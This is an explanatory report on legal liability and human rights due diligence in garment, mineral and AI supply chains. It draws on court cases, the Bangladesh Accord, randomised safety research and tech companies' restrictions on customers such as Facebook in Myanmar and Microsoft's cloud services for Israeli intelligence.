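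The plaintiffs in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* sued in 2011, mainly under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets US federal courts hear foreigners' claims over violations of international law. An appeals court revived the case in 2023, but the US Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three on 23 June 2026. It held that federal courts may not create new rights to sue for violations of international law, because that power belongs to Congress. The majority left in place only three kinds of claim familiar in the eighteenth century: offences against ambassadors, violations of safe conduct, and piracy.

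The Court also rejected a claim against two Cisco executives under a separate law on torture. That law allows claims against people who subject someone to torture, and the Court found that it does not cover those who only help. The ruling ended the lawsuit (Reuters, *U.S. Supreme Court ends suit alleging Cisco helped China pursue Falun Gong*, 2026).

The Court did not decide whether Cisco had knowingly helped the persecution, and the allegations never went to trial. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision bars almost every future victim's claim under the statute. For example, an activist abroad whom the police arrested with the help of an American company's AI could no longer use the statute to sue the company, even with proof that it had designed the system for that purpose. The activist would have to try ordinary negligence law, another country's courts, or Congress.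 The decision does not affect claims like Garcia's and Mobley's, which rest on state law and discrimination statutes.

### Vedanta v. Lungowe: taking on supervision

Under English law, people harmed by a subsidiary can argue that its parent company owed them a duty of care. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued over pollution from a copper mine run by a subsidiary of the British company Vedanta, and the UK Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead in England. It held that a parent may owe a duty if it takes over, supervises or advises on the activity that does the harm, or if it publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries and then fails to do so. Owning the subsidiary is not enough on its own. The case later settled before any court decided whether Vedanta was liable.

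A developer and its customers are usually separate companies, and a court might refuse to extend the reasoning to them. The argument would be strongest if the developer had taken on a specific task. Suppose it promises to review every use of its model in hospitals, then approves a system that sorts emergency patients without reviewing it. The hospital and its patients may have relied on that promise. A claim based on a general statement that the developer cares about safety would be much weaker.

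Companies may promise and supervise less to avoid liability. English negligence law reduces this risk somewhat, because a supplier can owe a duty over foreseeable injuries from its product whether or not it promised to supervise anyone.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will give some injured people a clearer route to sue. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the older rules continue to apply to earlier products. National laws have to put the directive into effect.

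The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. This largely avoids a dispute in the United States. Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes how social media companies there have argued that product liability cannot apply to them because they offer services.

Several companies in an AI supply chain can be liable:

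- **The manufacturer of the finished product** is liable if the product is defective. For a medical advice app, this would normally be the company that sells the app.
- **The maker of a defective component** is liable if the component made the product defective. The developer of the model inside the app could fall into this group. It has a defence if the fault lay in the app's design or in the app maker's instructions.
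- **A company that substantially modifies a product** outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, counts as its manufacturer. It is not liable for defects in parts that its changes did not affect.

These roles don't depend on the AI Act's one-third compute threshold, so a small company that fine-tunes a model for its own app can be liable as the app's manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects the software causes in that product. An AI company that publishes an open-weight model to attract paying customers may find it hard to claim the exemption.

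If several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them (joint and several liability). Suppose a defective model in a health app injures a patient, who is owed €100,000. The patient could collect it all from the developer, which could then try to recover a share from the app maker. A supplier cannot use a contract to avoid the patient's claim, and it cannot reduce what it owes because someone else's act contributed to the harm.

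The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but judges can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the judge must presume that the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can then try to disprove it.

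The main weakness is the narrow range of harm that counts:

| Invented example | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A medical chatbot gives wrong advice and the patient's kidneys are damaged | Yes |
| A companion chatbot causes a teenager's depression | Yes, if the condition is medically recognised |
| A faulty update destroys a family's files | Yes, for financial losses such as the cost of recovering them |
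| A biased hiring tool rejects an applicant | No |
| A model reveals someone's private information | Not for the loss of privacy alone |

The directive would therefore have suited a case like Garcia's far better than one like Mobley's. A rejected applicant in Europe has to use discrimination or data protection law, and those laws are easier to apply to the employer than to a developer further up the chain.

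The European Commission tried to help other claimants with its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022, which covered claims based on fault. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a company's fault and what its system produced. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. Although the presumption would not have established who was at fault, it would have helped a claimant who could prove that a developer skipped a required check but could not trace the effect through the model.

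### Disagreement in the United Kingdom

The UK is not bound by the EU's new rules, and two British bodies gave different accounts of its law in 2026. In July, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes guidance on how English law applies to new technology, issued a non-binding statement on harm that AI causes unintentionally. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's summary, English law is generally flexible enough to deal with such cases through contract, negligence and other familiar rules. Another firm, A&O Shearman, adds that duties will depend heavily on the facts at each point in the AI supply chain, and that evidence and causation will be central to disputes.

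The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers, was much less satisfied. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. The committee called the law on AI "patchy and confused". The problems it listed with existing protection include the difficulty of identifying what caused a harm and uncertainty about legal liability. An AI system can be so opaque that nobody knows why it produced a result, and people often do not know that AI has been used on them.

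The committee also found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to spot risks. It wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it, and it called for an AI bill and a dedicated regulator.

The Taskforce and the committee disagree less than they seem to, because the Taskforce's statement does not cover data protection or the use of AI by public authorities, which are central to the committee's concerns. A judge may well be able to apply negligence law to a chatbot that injures a patient, while a prisoner whom a biased system labels as dangerous has no practical way to find out what went wrong. They differ more on contracts. The Taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability for AI, but a contract between a developer and a deployer usually reflects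 their bargaining power, and the injured person had no say in it.

The government has not committed to a bill. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline for the government's response has passed without any commitments.

### Does due diligence protect a company or incriminate it?

Lawyers quoted in Law360's *UK Human Rights Plans Could Bolster Claims With Paper Trail* warn that the UK's separate plan to make human rights due diligence compulsory could lead to more lawsuits, because companies would create records of what they knew and how they responded. The plan has revived this old worry among companies.

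The cases give some support to this concern. Garcia used research by Google's employees to argue that Google knew about the danger. In *Vedanta*, the parent company's published statements about supervising its subsidiaries helped the villagers' case. A company might conclude that it is safer not to investigate, or to have lawyers run the tests so that the results stay confidential.

Avoiding knowledge is a poor defence in a negligence claim, since a judge can ask what a careful company would have found out. Suppose two developers sell models that give dangerous medical advice. One never tested for the fault, while the other found it, warned its customers and corrected it within a week. The second developer has far more documents that a claimant could obtain, but most of them support its defence. Such records are damaging mainly when a company found a serious problem and did nothing, and there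 is little reason for a law meant to prevent harm to protect that company.

The records also help more with some claims than with others. They can show reasonable care in a negligence case, and they may show that a developer did not knowingly help a customer break the law. They are much less useful in strict product liability, where a careful company can still be liable for a defective product. Careful testing does make a defect less likely, though. The same is broadly true of disparate impact claims, where good intentions are not a defense, but early testing may lead a company to correct a bias before anyone sues.

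Parliament could reduce companies' incentive to stay ignorant by giving them a defence if they prove that their due diligence was adequate. Under UK law, a company whose staff pay bribes on its behalf already has a similar defence if it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A defence like this for human rights would reward real checks, but only if the company had to disclose its test results and complaints to the court. If it could rely on its policies and keep the test results confidential, a claimant like Mobley would be no better off.

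## What has due diligence achieved in garment and mineral supply chains?

Due diligence has made many garment factories safer, but mainly where independent engineers inspected them and buyers were willing to withdraw orders. Ordinary private audits missed hazards that killed more than a thousand people. A US rule on minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo led buyers to stop buying from miners it was meant to help. Researchers have studied the French and German due diligence laws mostly through company data, so they know little about whether the laws have helped workers.

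### Two factories that auditors had visited

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed about 260 people. A few weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions, including health and safety. The Italian company RINA issued the certificate after a local subcontractor audited the factory, according to *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan*, a case report by the legal campaign group ECCHR. The factory's main customer was the German discount retailer KiK.

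The workers were trapped behind barred windows with only one exit open, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors certified Pakistani factory as safe before disaster*. RINA told Just Style, a trade publication, that the factory met the standard at the time of the audit. A manager can unlock a door for an audit and lock it again afterwards, but the barred windows are harder to explain that way. RINA later refused to sign a mediated agreement that would have led to payments to the families (Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* gives the campaigners' account).

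Seven months after the fire, on 24 April 2013, the eight-storey Rana Plaza building collapsed near Dhaka in Bangladesh, killing 1,134 people and injuring about 2,500. It housed five factories that made clothes for Western brands. *Five Years After Rana Plaza* (Barrett, Baumann-Pauly and Gu, 2018) reports that the day before the collapse, workers noticed deep cracks in the walls and pillars, a local engineer declared the building unsafe, and police ordered everyone out. The owner insisted nothing was wrong, and factory managers told employees to come back the next day or risk losing their jobs.

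The top four floors were illegal and had too few supporting walls. When the power failed that morning, heavy generators started up on the upper floors, and their vibrations brought the building down.

The German firm TÜV Rheinland had audited one of the Rana Plaza factories a few months before the building collapsed. ECCHR's *More for show than safety* says that checking the structure may not have been part of the job, but that the audit report still described the building's construction quality as good. Bureau Veritas had inspected for the Canadian retailer Loblaw, but according to BTW Media's account of a Canadian court case, its auditors were not structural engineers and Loblaw had not expressly asked them to assess the structure. A manager at Primark, which also bought from Rana Plaza, said its staff would look "inside the building, but not onto the floor above or below".

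The audits missed the danger, but everyone knew about it on the last day. Even an accurate report would not have saved workers who could not afford to refuse to go in.

ECCHR blames the way companies buy audits. The factory or its customer pays the auditor, managers often know the date of the visit, and workers rarely get to speak to auditors away from the factory. A factory that wants a certificate without paying for repairs has a reason to look for a lenient auditor. ECCHR is not a neutral observer, because it brought complaints over both disasters, but the most detailed early research on audits also found that they achieved little by themselves.

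*Does monitoring improve labor standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) used Nike's own records to analyse audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries from 1998 to 2005. Locke and colleagues found that monitoring alone produced only limited results, despite Nike's considerable spending on inspections. Conditions seemed to improve significantly when suppliers also got help with scheduling, quality and efficiency. A factory that plans its work badly has to make up the time with overtime, and recording the overtime in an audit does not improve the planning. The study was not an experiment, so the suppliers that received help may have differed from the rest in other ways.

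### How the Bangladesh Accord worked

Three weeks after Rana Plaza fell, clothing brands and trade unions signed a different kind of agreement. Forty brands joined at first, and 220 had done so by July 2015, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) was a contract, and its main terms were these:

- **Joint control.** Unions and companies had up to three seats each on the steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization.
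- **Independent inspection.** The committee appointed a chief inspector who could not work for a brand, a union or a factory, and it could not interfere with inspections or reports.
- **Publication.** Managers, workers' representatives and brands received each report within two weeks, and the public within about six more.
- **Repairs.** Brands had to make their suppliers carry out repairs on a fixed schedule, and stop buying from any supplier that still refused after a warning.
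- **Money.** Brands paid for the inspections, up to $500,000 a year each. They also had to agree terms with their larger suppliers that made repairs affordable, and keep up their orders for at least two years if this was commercially viable.
- **Workers' protection.** Factories had to keep paying workers for up to six months during closures for repairs, and let them refuse to enter a building they reasonably thought unsafe.
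- **Arbitration.** Either side could take a dispute to the committee, then to binding arbitration, and then have a court in the company's home country enforce the result.

By 2018 the inspectors had recorded 130,211 safety problems in 2,024 factories, an average of 64 each. Ninety-seven percent of the factories had no safe way out in a fire, and more than 70% had structural additions that did not appear in their plans. Repairs cost an average of about $250,000 per factory.

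The agreement has since gone through several versions, and the RMG Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi body set up in 2020, now runs the inspections. At the end of September 2026 the programme covered 248 brands, 1,766 factories and 2.8 million workers, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* (2026). RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) counts 156,325 problems at the factories covered in June. Inspectors have confirmed repairs to 81% of them, while factories say they have fixed 88%.

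Results vary widely around the average. The council only recently began regular follow-up visits for boilers, which can explode. Factories report fixing 73% of the boiler problems, but inspectors have confirmed fixes for only 13%. Of the 156,325 problems, 60,413 (about 39%) turned up only on later visits, either because the first inspection missed them or because they did not yet exist.

Unions used the arbitration clause twice, in 2016 cases against two brands whose names the tribunal kept confidential. Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018 (Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018)). IndustriALL, one of the two global union federations behind the cases, announced that one brand had agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for workers. The repair money came to at most about $13,000 per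 factory, a small part of the average repair bill. Even so, the cases showed that a brand could not simply ignore the agreement it had signed.

### Were workers better off?

Deaths in Bangladesh's garment industry fell from about 71 a year to 17 in the five years after the Accord began, according to NYU Stern's *Research on worker safety at factories in Bangladesh* (2019). Barrett and colleagues found that accidents with more than five deaths or ten injuries fell from 17 in 2013 to four in 2017. The total number of accidents, nearly all of them fires, barely changed, from 21 to 20. This is what one would expect if alarms and clear exits were helping people escape fires.

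But the repairs cannot explain the whole fall. Only two serious accidents happened in 2014, when inspectors had barely finished their first visits and few factories had completed expensive repairs. Managers may have become more careful after Rana Plaza, and brands may have dropped the worst buildings. Without a comparison group, it's impossible to say how many lives the Accord itself saved.

Workers also seem to have paid for some of the improvement. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) used six rounds of a national labour survey to compare garment workers with a weighted group of other workers who had followed similar trends before 2013. Working conditions improved, but by 2016 women's wages were 20% lower than they would otherwise have been, according to Evidensia's summary of the paper. The researchers think employers were recovering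 the cost of better conditions. Their estimate covers everything that changed after the collapse, including a higher minimum wage and brands' growing reluctance to use small factories, so it does not isolate the Accord's effect.

The brands' own buying made matters worse. Anner (2018) found in *Binding Power* that the prices they paid to Bangladeshi factories fell by 13% after Rana Plaza, although the Accord had promised terms that would make repairs affordable. Factory managers interviewed for an article on LSE Blogs said they had received no loans or other help with safety improvements. Walmart, which belonged to a separate American scheme, did offer $50 million in loan guarantees, but its head of responsible sourcing told Barrett and colleagues that most suppliers ended up borrowing locally.

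The largest gap was among subcontractors. Big factories pass on work they cannot finish in time to smaller ones, often without the brand's knowledge, and these smaller factories had no contract that an inspector could use. Barrett and colleagues thought there might be as many as 3,000 of these factories. They visited one with 150 employees that was making sportswear for Italian labels. The owner showed them detailed blueprints for a fire-prevention system, which he had needed to register with a trade association, but he had installed none of it. An engineer estimated that the fire and electrical work would cost $130,000.

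### A randomised trial of safety committees

Several large American retailers refused to join the Accord because of the unions' role and the binding arbitration. They formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose 29 members included Walmart, Gap and Target. Its board had no union representatives, but like the Accord, it inspected factories, supervised repairs and suspended factories that would not cooperate. It suspended 179 in five and a half years.

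Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees with equal numbers of managers and workers, but the government hardly enforced it. The Alliance decided to enforce the rule itself, in stages, which allowed the economist Laura Boudreau to run an experiment. In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, she compares 41 factories that she randomly assigned to go first with 43 that had to wait. Together they employed nearly 92,000 people. The first group's committees got two days of training and six months of close monitoring, and factories that repeatedly failed to report their progress risked suspension.

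About five months after the first visit, she found the following:

- Compliance with the law on committees rose by 0.22 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much factories typically differ from one another, so this is a modest gain.
- An index of physical safety and safety awareness rose by 0.16 standard deviations, also a small improvement. Most of it came from better results on a checklist of conditions on the factory floor.
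- The share of workers who went to the factory's clinic fell by 15–16% in the 62 factories with usable records.
- Wages, employment and productivity did not measurably suffer.

Injuries in the factories' official registers rose slightly, mostly minor ones. Boudreau had expected this might happen, because a stronger committee encourages people to report injuries. A company that opens a good complaints channel may likewise record more problems for a while.

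At about ten months, after the close monitoring had ended, compliance was still higher. The safety index was also higher, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The benefits were much larger in well-managed factories. Badly managed ones did not improve, and their workers reported lower job satisfaction.

This is the strongest study in the field because the factories that went first were chosen at random. It shows that buyers can get suppliers to obey a law that the government does not enforce. It is less informative about the rare, deadly disasters that prompted the programme, because no worker died at any of the factories during the trial. The results may also not apply to other suppliers, because all the factories already had a committee, at least on paper, and supplied companies that could suspend them.

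The threat of losing orders seems to matter. Boudreau cites research on Gap's suppliers in which a failing audit grade improved a factory's compliance if it carried that risk.

### Conflict minerals and buyers who leave

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo have made money from mines that produce tin, tungsten and tantalum, metals used in electronics. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in 2010, requires manufacturers to check the origin of such minerals and report whether their purchases might be financing armed groups, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's College of Agricultural and Life Sciences.

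Companies could still legally buy Congolese minerals under Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, but it was hard to prove that ore from a small mine was conflict-free and much easier to buy from another country. *What's Wrong with Dodd-Frank 1502?* (Seay, 2012) called the result a de facto ban on Congolese mineral exports. It estimated that this had put between tens of thousands and two million miners out of work before the government had put the rules into effect. The estimate is very uncertain, but even the lower end is a lot of people in a region with few other jobs.

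In an interview with Slade in *Dodd-Frank and Death in the Congo*, Dominic Parker, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, estimated that section 1502 had tripled the frequency of looting and attacks on civilians in the two years after Congress passed it. One explanation is that a militia living off a mine has some reason to let the miners work, but may turn to robbery when the income stops. Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights*, also linked the rule to infant mortality near the mines.

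Seay, one of the rule's sharpest critics, accepted that it had achieved its immediate purpose of ending most of the trade in Congolese conflict minerals. Parker's figures on violence cover only the first two years, and benefits may have come later if tracing schemes allowed clean mines to sell again or militias weakened. The Congolese government also suspended mining in the east for about six months from September 2010, which makes it harder to isolate the American law's effect. But the evidence of early harm is stronger than the evidence of later benefit, and improvements years afterwards would not have supported people who lost their income in 2011.

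Section 1502 held companies accountable for links to armed groups but not for the harm they caused by leaving the region, so leaving was the cheapest way to comply. The Accord addressed this problem by requiring brands to maintain orders from larger suppliers for two years and to make reasonable efforts to find safe jobs for workers whose factories lost business. Under the Accord, brands ended relationships to penalize individual factories that refused repairs. Companies that respond to a risk by leaving a whole region penalize careful suppliers along with the others.

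### Have due diligence laws changed more than paperwork?

France has had a general due diligence law for large companies since 2017, long enough for researchers to look for effects. They have mostly studied the companies, because company data are easier to get than data on workers at suppliers.

*ESG Ratings and the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) found that the law was associated with lower social and environmental scores for companies. ESG scores are commercial ratings of how companies handle environmental, social and governance matters. The law may have made companies reveal problems they used to keep quiet about, or it may have led them to write cautious documents for their lawyers and do less in practice. Ratings depend heavily on what companies disclose, so they are a poor way to tell which happened.

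Reinsberg and Steinert (2025), in *The French duty of vigilance law*, compared the performance of 11,504 French firms before and after the law and found no evidence that it hurt business. This weakens a common objection to due diligence laws, though a law can also do little harm to business because companies do little to comply with it.

The plans companies publish under the French law suggest many have done little. Asser Institute's *Is mandatory human rights and environmental due diligence a paper tiger?* attributes the plans' vagueness to the law's general wording, a lack of government guidance and companies' fear of disclosing too much. It counted at least 16 formal notices demanding that companies comply, and found that procedural disputes had slowed the courts. Judges have begun to ask for more, and *Civil liability for lead firms in GVCs* describes an appeal judgment against the French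 postal company La Poste as setting out more concrete expectations, based on the actual risks, for what a plan must contain.

The German evidence has a similar limit. Under a plan in a leaked 2020 government paper, the law would apply to firms with at least 500 employees. Koetter, Ludolph and colleagues (2025) compared firms just above that size with smaller ones. Their method can show how companies change their business abroad when they expect a law, but not whether a supplier's workers are safer.

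The laws have produced plans, reports and some lawsuits. It is still unclear whether they have made workplaces safer, and finding out would require the kind of inspection records that the Accord collects.

### Complaints about a single workplace

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) uses a narrower method. Its Rapid Response Labor Mechanism deals with individual workplaces in Mexico where workers cannot freely form a union or bargain collectively (Brookings, *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico*, 2026). A union can complain to the US government, which can ask Mexico to investigate. If the problem continues, the United States can suspend the tariff benefits on goods from that workplace, so the employer has something to lose even if its customers do not care about the violation.

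In June 2025, for example, a union complained that Transportista Kamu, a trucking firm that carries Hyundai's products across the border, had fired drivers for union activity. Both governments found that it had. Under a plan announced in February 2026, the drivers got their jobs back with back pay, and the firm later agreed to let union organisers in, according to Rethink Trade (2026), which had helped bring the complaint.

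The United States started 37 USMCA labor cases at 36 facilities in Mexico between July 2020 and June 2025, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins*. The mechanism has delivered results in individual workplaces, but 37 cases is very few for a country of Mexico's size. A United Steelworkers official quoted in the review said that it "has not actually changed the reality". The union also complains that cases can take more than a year and that the wage gap with the United States has not narrowed.

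The mechanism also depends on politics. The United States lost the first case that went to an independent panel, over a mine in Zacatecas (Kagan, *Mexico Prevails in First USMCA RRM Panel Decision*, 2024). In July 2026, the United States declined to renew the trade agreement in its current form, according to Legis1. As of October, the mechanism was still in force but under negotiation (ICPA, *Labor*, 2026).

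### What separated success from failure

Five conditions seem to have mattered:

1. **The inspectors looked for the right hazard.** Accord engineers checked pillars and fire exits. The Rana Plaza auditors checked working conditions in a building that was about to fall down.
2. **Refusing had a price.** Factories could lose their orders, and Mexican employers their tariff benefits.
3. **The supplier was able to improve.** Nike's suppliers did better with practical help, and badly managed factories in Boudreau's trial gained nothing.
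4. **The buyers stayed.** The Accord tied them to Bangladesh for a time, while section 1502 left them free to walk away from Congo.
5. **The workplace was known.** Subcontractors that did not appear on any brand's list got no inspections.

It is less certain that the contract had to be legally binding. Barrett and colleagues judged that the Alliance, which had no comparable liability clause, worked in much the same way as the Accord. The binding Accord did give unions a way to make a reluctant brand pay, and it has lasted longer. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, and 22 of its 29 members joined a successor with similar tasks, while the Accord's successors have grown and spread to Pakistan. But American and European brands also differed in other ways, so comparing the two schemes cannot settle whether the contract had to be binding.

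### Who could inspect an AI system?

An engineer can spot a blocked fire exit in a garment factory in a minute. Discrimination by an AI model that screens rental applications is harder to detect, because a single rejection doesn't reveal it. An inspector would have to compare thousands of decisions, which would require the landlord's records as well as access to the model.

Audits of AI companies also need to examine the right hazard. An AI company's information security certificate would be irrelevant to a tenant rejected by its software, just as a factory's clean record on overtime was irrelevant to workers in a building with cracked pillars. Buyers should ask what the auditor tested, and for whom.

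Audits of AI would also go out of date faster. Even in buildings, more than a third of the problems on the council's list were found after the first inspection. A developer can replace a hosted model overnight, and a customer can change the model's instructions in minutes. Regular checks and a complaints channel would therefore matter more than a certificate valid for several years.

The way inspectors are paid is the easiest condition to copy. If each developer hires its own auditor, that auditor will be in the same position as RINA. Developers and large deployers could instead pay into a common fund in proportion to their sales, and a committee that includes affected groups could appoint the inspectors.

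### Who could sign an AI accord?

The Accord brought together more than 200 brands and inspected about 2,000 factories, so the number of companies would not prevent a similar agreement for AI, where only a handful of companies develop the leading general-purpose models. Companies that use hosted models already have contracts with the developer or a cloud company, and those contracts could require the users to accept inspections. This would not work for open-weight models, because the developer has no contract with most of the people who download them. These people resemble the subcontractors in Bangladesh, except that the subcontractors received orders from known factories, while people who download a model need no such connection.

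It is harder to find someone to sign for the people at risk. Garment workers had unions, which could sit on the committee, read the reports and start arbitration. Unions could do the same for people affected by AI that ranks job applicants or monitors staff. Tenants, debtors and benefit claimants are more scattered, and a person may be a rejected applicant for only a week. Tenants' associations and consumer groups could sign on their behalf, but few have the money for arbitration in The Hague, so the companies would have to fund it. Without a party that can bring a case, a promise by developers would be almost impossible to enforce.

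### Does the harm stay in one place?

Central testing is more valuable in AI than it was in clothing. A cracked pillar endangers only the people in one building, and correcting one factory did nothing for the next. A bias in a general model can affect applicants in thousands of companies at once, possibly without any one company having enough cases to notice it. A developer that hosts its model can also correct a fault for all its customers at the same time, but each copy of an open-weight model has to be corrected separately.

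Many harms from AI, however, can be traced to a particular organisation. A debt collector that tells a model to threaten people, or a benefits office that stops payments too quickly, is as identifiable as a factory in Dhaka. A complaint procedure like the one in USMCA could work in these cases, since it would involve investigating only one organisation's use of the system and could require that organisation to reverse its decisions. The Mexican drivers knew who had fired them and suspected why, but job applicants often don't know that software was involved, so organisations would also need a duty to tell people when it is.

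### The powerful company is often the seller

The biggest difference between the garment and AI supply chains is financial. A clothing brand can drop a dangerous factory and buy its shirts from one of many others, so its threat to leave frightens the factory and costs the brand little. A large AI developer is often the seller, with much smaller customers. It can threaten to cut them off, which would hurt a company whose product depends on the model, but the developer loses revenue each time it does so.

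Buyers' pressure on AI developers is even weaker, unless large buyers act together as the garment brands did. For example, several governments and banks could agree to buy only from developers that let independent inspectors test their models and publish the results. They would also have to agree what to do if a developer refused, because the Bangladesh Accord's inspections depended on the brands' willingness to stop buying from factories.

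Clothing brands inspected factories while paying them less for each shirt. The real price of clothing entering the United States fell by 48% between 1989 and 2010. An AI developer could use its power over customers in a similar way, by requiring them to test for bias while withholding its own test results, or by pressing them to adopt a new model before they have had time to check it. An inspection that covers only the weaker company would miss the stronger company's conduct.

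## What happened when technology companies tried to change their customers' conduct?

Technology companies have cut off or restricted customers over human rights concerns several times, but usually only after outsiders exposed the problem. The customers could often turn to another supplier, and there is little evidence that the people at risk became safer. Anthropic set its limits in advance, and its customer, the US defence department, punished it for refusing to drop them.

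### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook supplied free accounts and pages in Myanmar, and software that ranked the posts people saw. By 2018 it had about 20 million users there, many of whom used little else on the internet. The army secretly ran pages about pop stars and other celebrities, and used them to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing and burning that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh.

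Researchers and local groups had warned Facebook about hate speech in Myanmar since at least 2013, but in early 2015 only two of its reviewers spoke Burmese, according to a Reuters investigation. In 2018 a UN fact-finding mission called the company's response "slow and ineffective". Facebook then published an assessment it had commissioned from BSR, which interviewed about 60 people in Myanmar. The company agreed it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

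In August 2018, on the day UN investigators released their main findings on Myanmar, Facebook banned 20 people and organisations, including the head of the country's army. The pages and accounts it removed had almost 12 million followers. By the end of the year it had hired about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers. It banned the army altogether after the coup of February 2021.

These measures came a year too late to help the Rohingya who had fled. They deprived the army of a large audience, but Facebook's content review remained unreliable. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight test advertisements calling for violence against the Rohingya, and Facebook approved all of them.

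People still disagree about what Meta, Facebook's owner, owes. Amnesty International concluded in 2022 that Meta had contributed to the harm, partly because its software promoted hateful posts, and that it therefore had a duty to help repair it. Rohingya refugees had asked the company for $1 million for education in their camps, but it replied that it did not engage directly in philanthropy. Treating remedy as philanthropy does not address whether the company contributed to the harm. The early warnings make it hard to argue that Facebook was only linked to the abuse and did not contribute to it.

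### Facial recognition for the police

Amazon sold Rekognition, a service that can compare a photograph with a database of faces, to a few American police forces. IBM sold similar software. Microsoft said it had not sold its competing product to US police departments.

IBM, Microsoft and Amazon all had evidence of errors in their facial analysis software by 2018 or 2019. Researchers at MIT found that IBM's software misjudged the sex of about 35% of darker-skinned women, and that Microsoft's and Amazon's also did much worse on them than on lighter-skinned men. The American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's software, Rekognition, to compare photographs of members of Congress with police mugshots, and it wrongly matched 28 of the members. Amazon objected that the test used a lower confidence threshold than it recommended to police.

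In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. The same month, Amazon paused police use of its facial recognition for a year to give Congress time to pass rules, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until a national law existed. Congress passed no such law that year, and in 2021 Amazon extended its pause indefinitely.

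The withdrawals probably changed little for people at risk of wrongful arrest, because many police forces used other suppliers. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he did not commit, after a false match by software from a different company, so none of the three announcements would have protected him. A 2024 legal settlement with Williams did more, since it stopped the city's police from arresting people solely because of a match.

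The promises were also narrower than they sounded. In 2023 IBM won a contract worth about £55 million to supply the British government with a system for matching fingerprints and photographs. It said this was consistent with its 2020 commitment because the system was not for mass surveillance. Amazon's pause covers police comparing faces in criminal investigations, so the FBI could plan to use Rekognition to find things such as weapons in images. Microsoft became stricter in one respect in 2024, when it banned US police from using its hosted OpenAI models for facial recognition.

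Critics can reasonably call this a publicity exercise, since the companies gave up little revenue. But the companies also drew Congress's attention to the problem, and no one can know how many more police forces would have bought the software from large, familiar vendors.

### Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence

Microsoft supplied cloud storage and AI services to Israel's defence ministry. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Much of the material was in the Netherlands. *From Silicon Valley to Gaza* (Adarsh, 2025) summarises the newspaper's claim that Microsoft's systems supported surveillance and the selection of targets.

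It is unclear what Microsoft knew earlier. Its chief executive met the unit's commander in 2021, but the company said it had not known that the unit would store civilians' calls. In May 2025 Microsoft said reviews had found no evidence that Israel's army had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza, but it conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own computers.

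After the August reports, Microsoft hired lawyers for a new review. On 25 September it said it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records without reading the customer's files, which shows that a supplier can sometimes investigate serious abuse without invading the privacy of everyone in the data.

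The practical effect is uncertain. According to the *Guardian*, the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first report and planned to store them with Amazon. If so, Microsoft's withdrawal did not end the surveillance. Microsoft also kept its other contracts with the ministry.

In June 2026 Microsoft announced stricter human rights checks on security customers worldwide and new ways for employees to report concerns, according to Edelson's *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200* (2026), a Hebrew report for the Israeli news site ynet. The dispute continued on 7 December 2026, when two campaign groups, the Rights Forum and Ekō, asked the Dutch data protection authority to examine Microsoft's storage of Palestinians' data. Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026) reports that a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands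 runs an Israeli military app for tracking Palestinians' movements.

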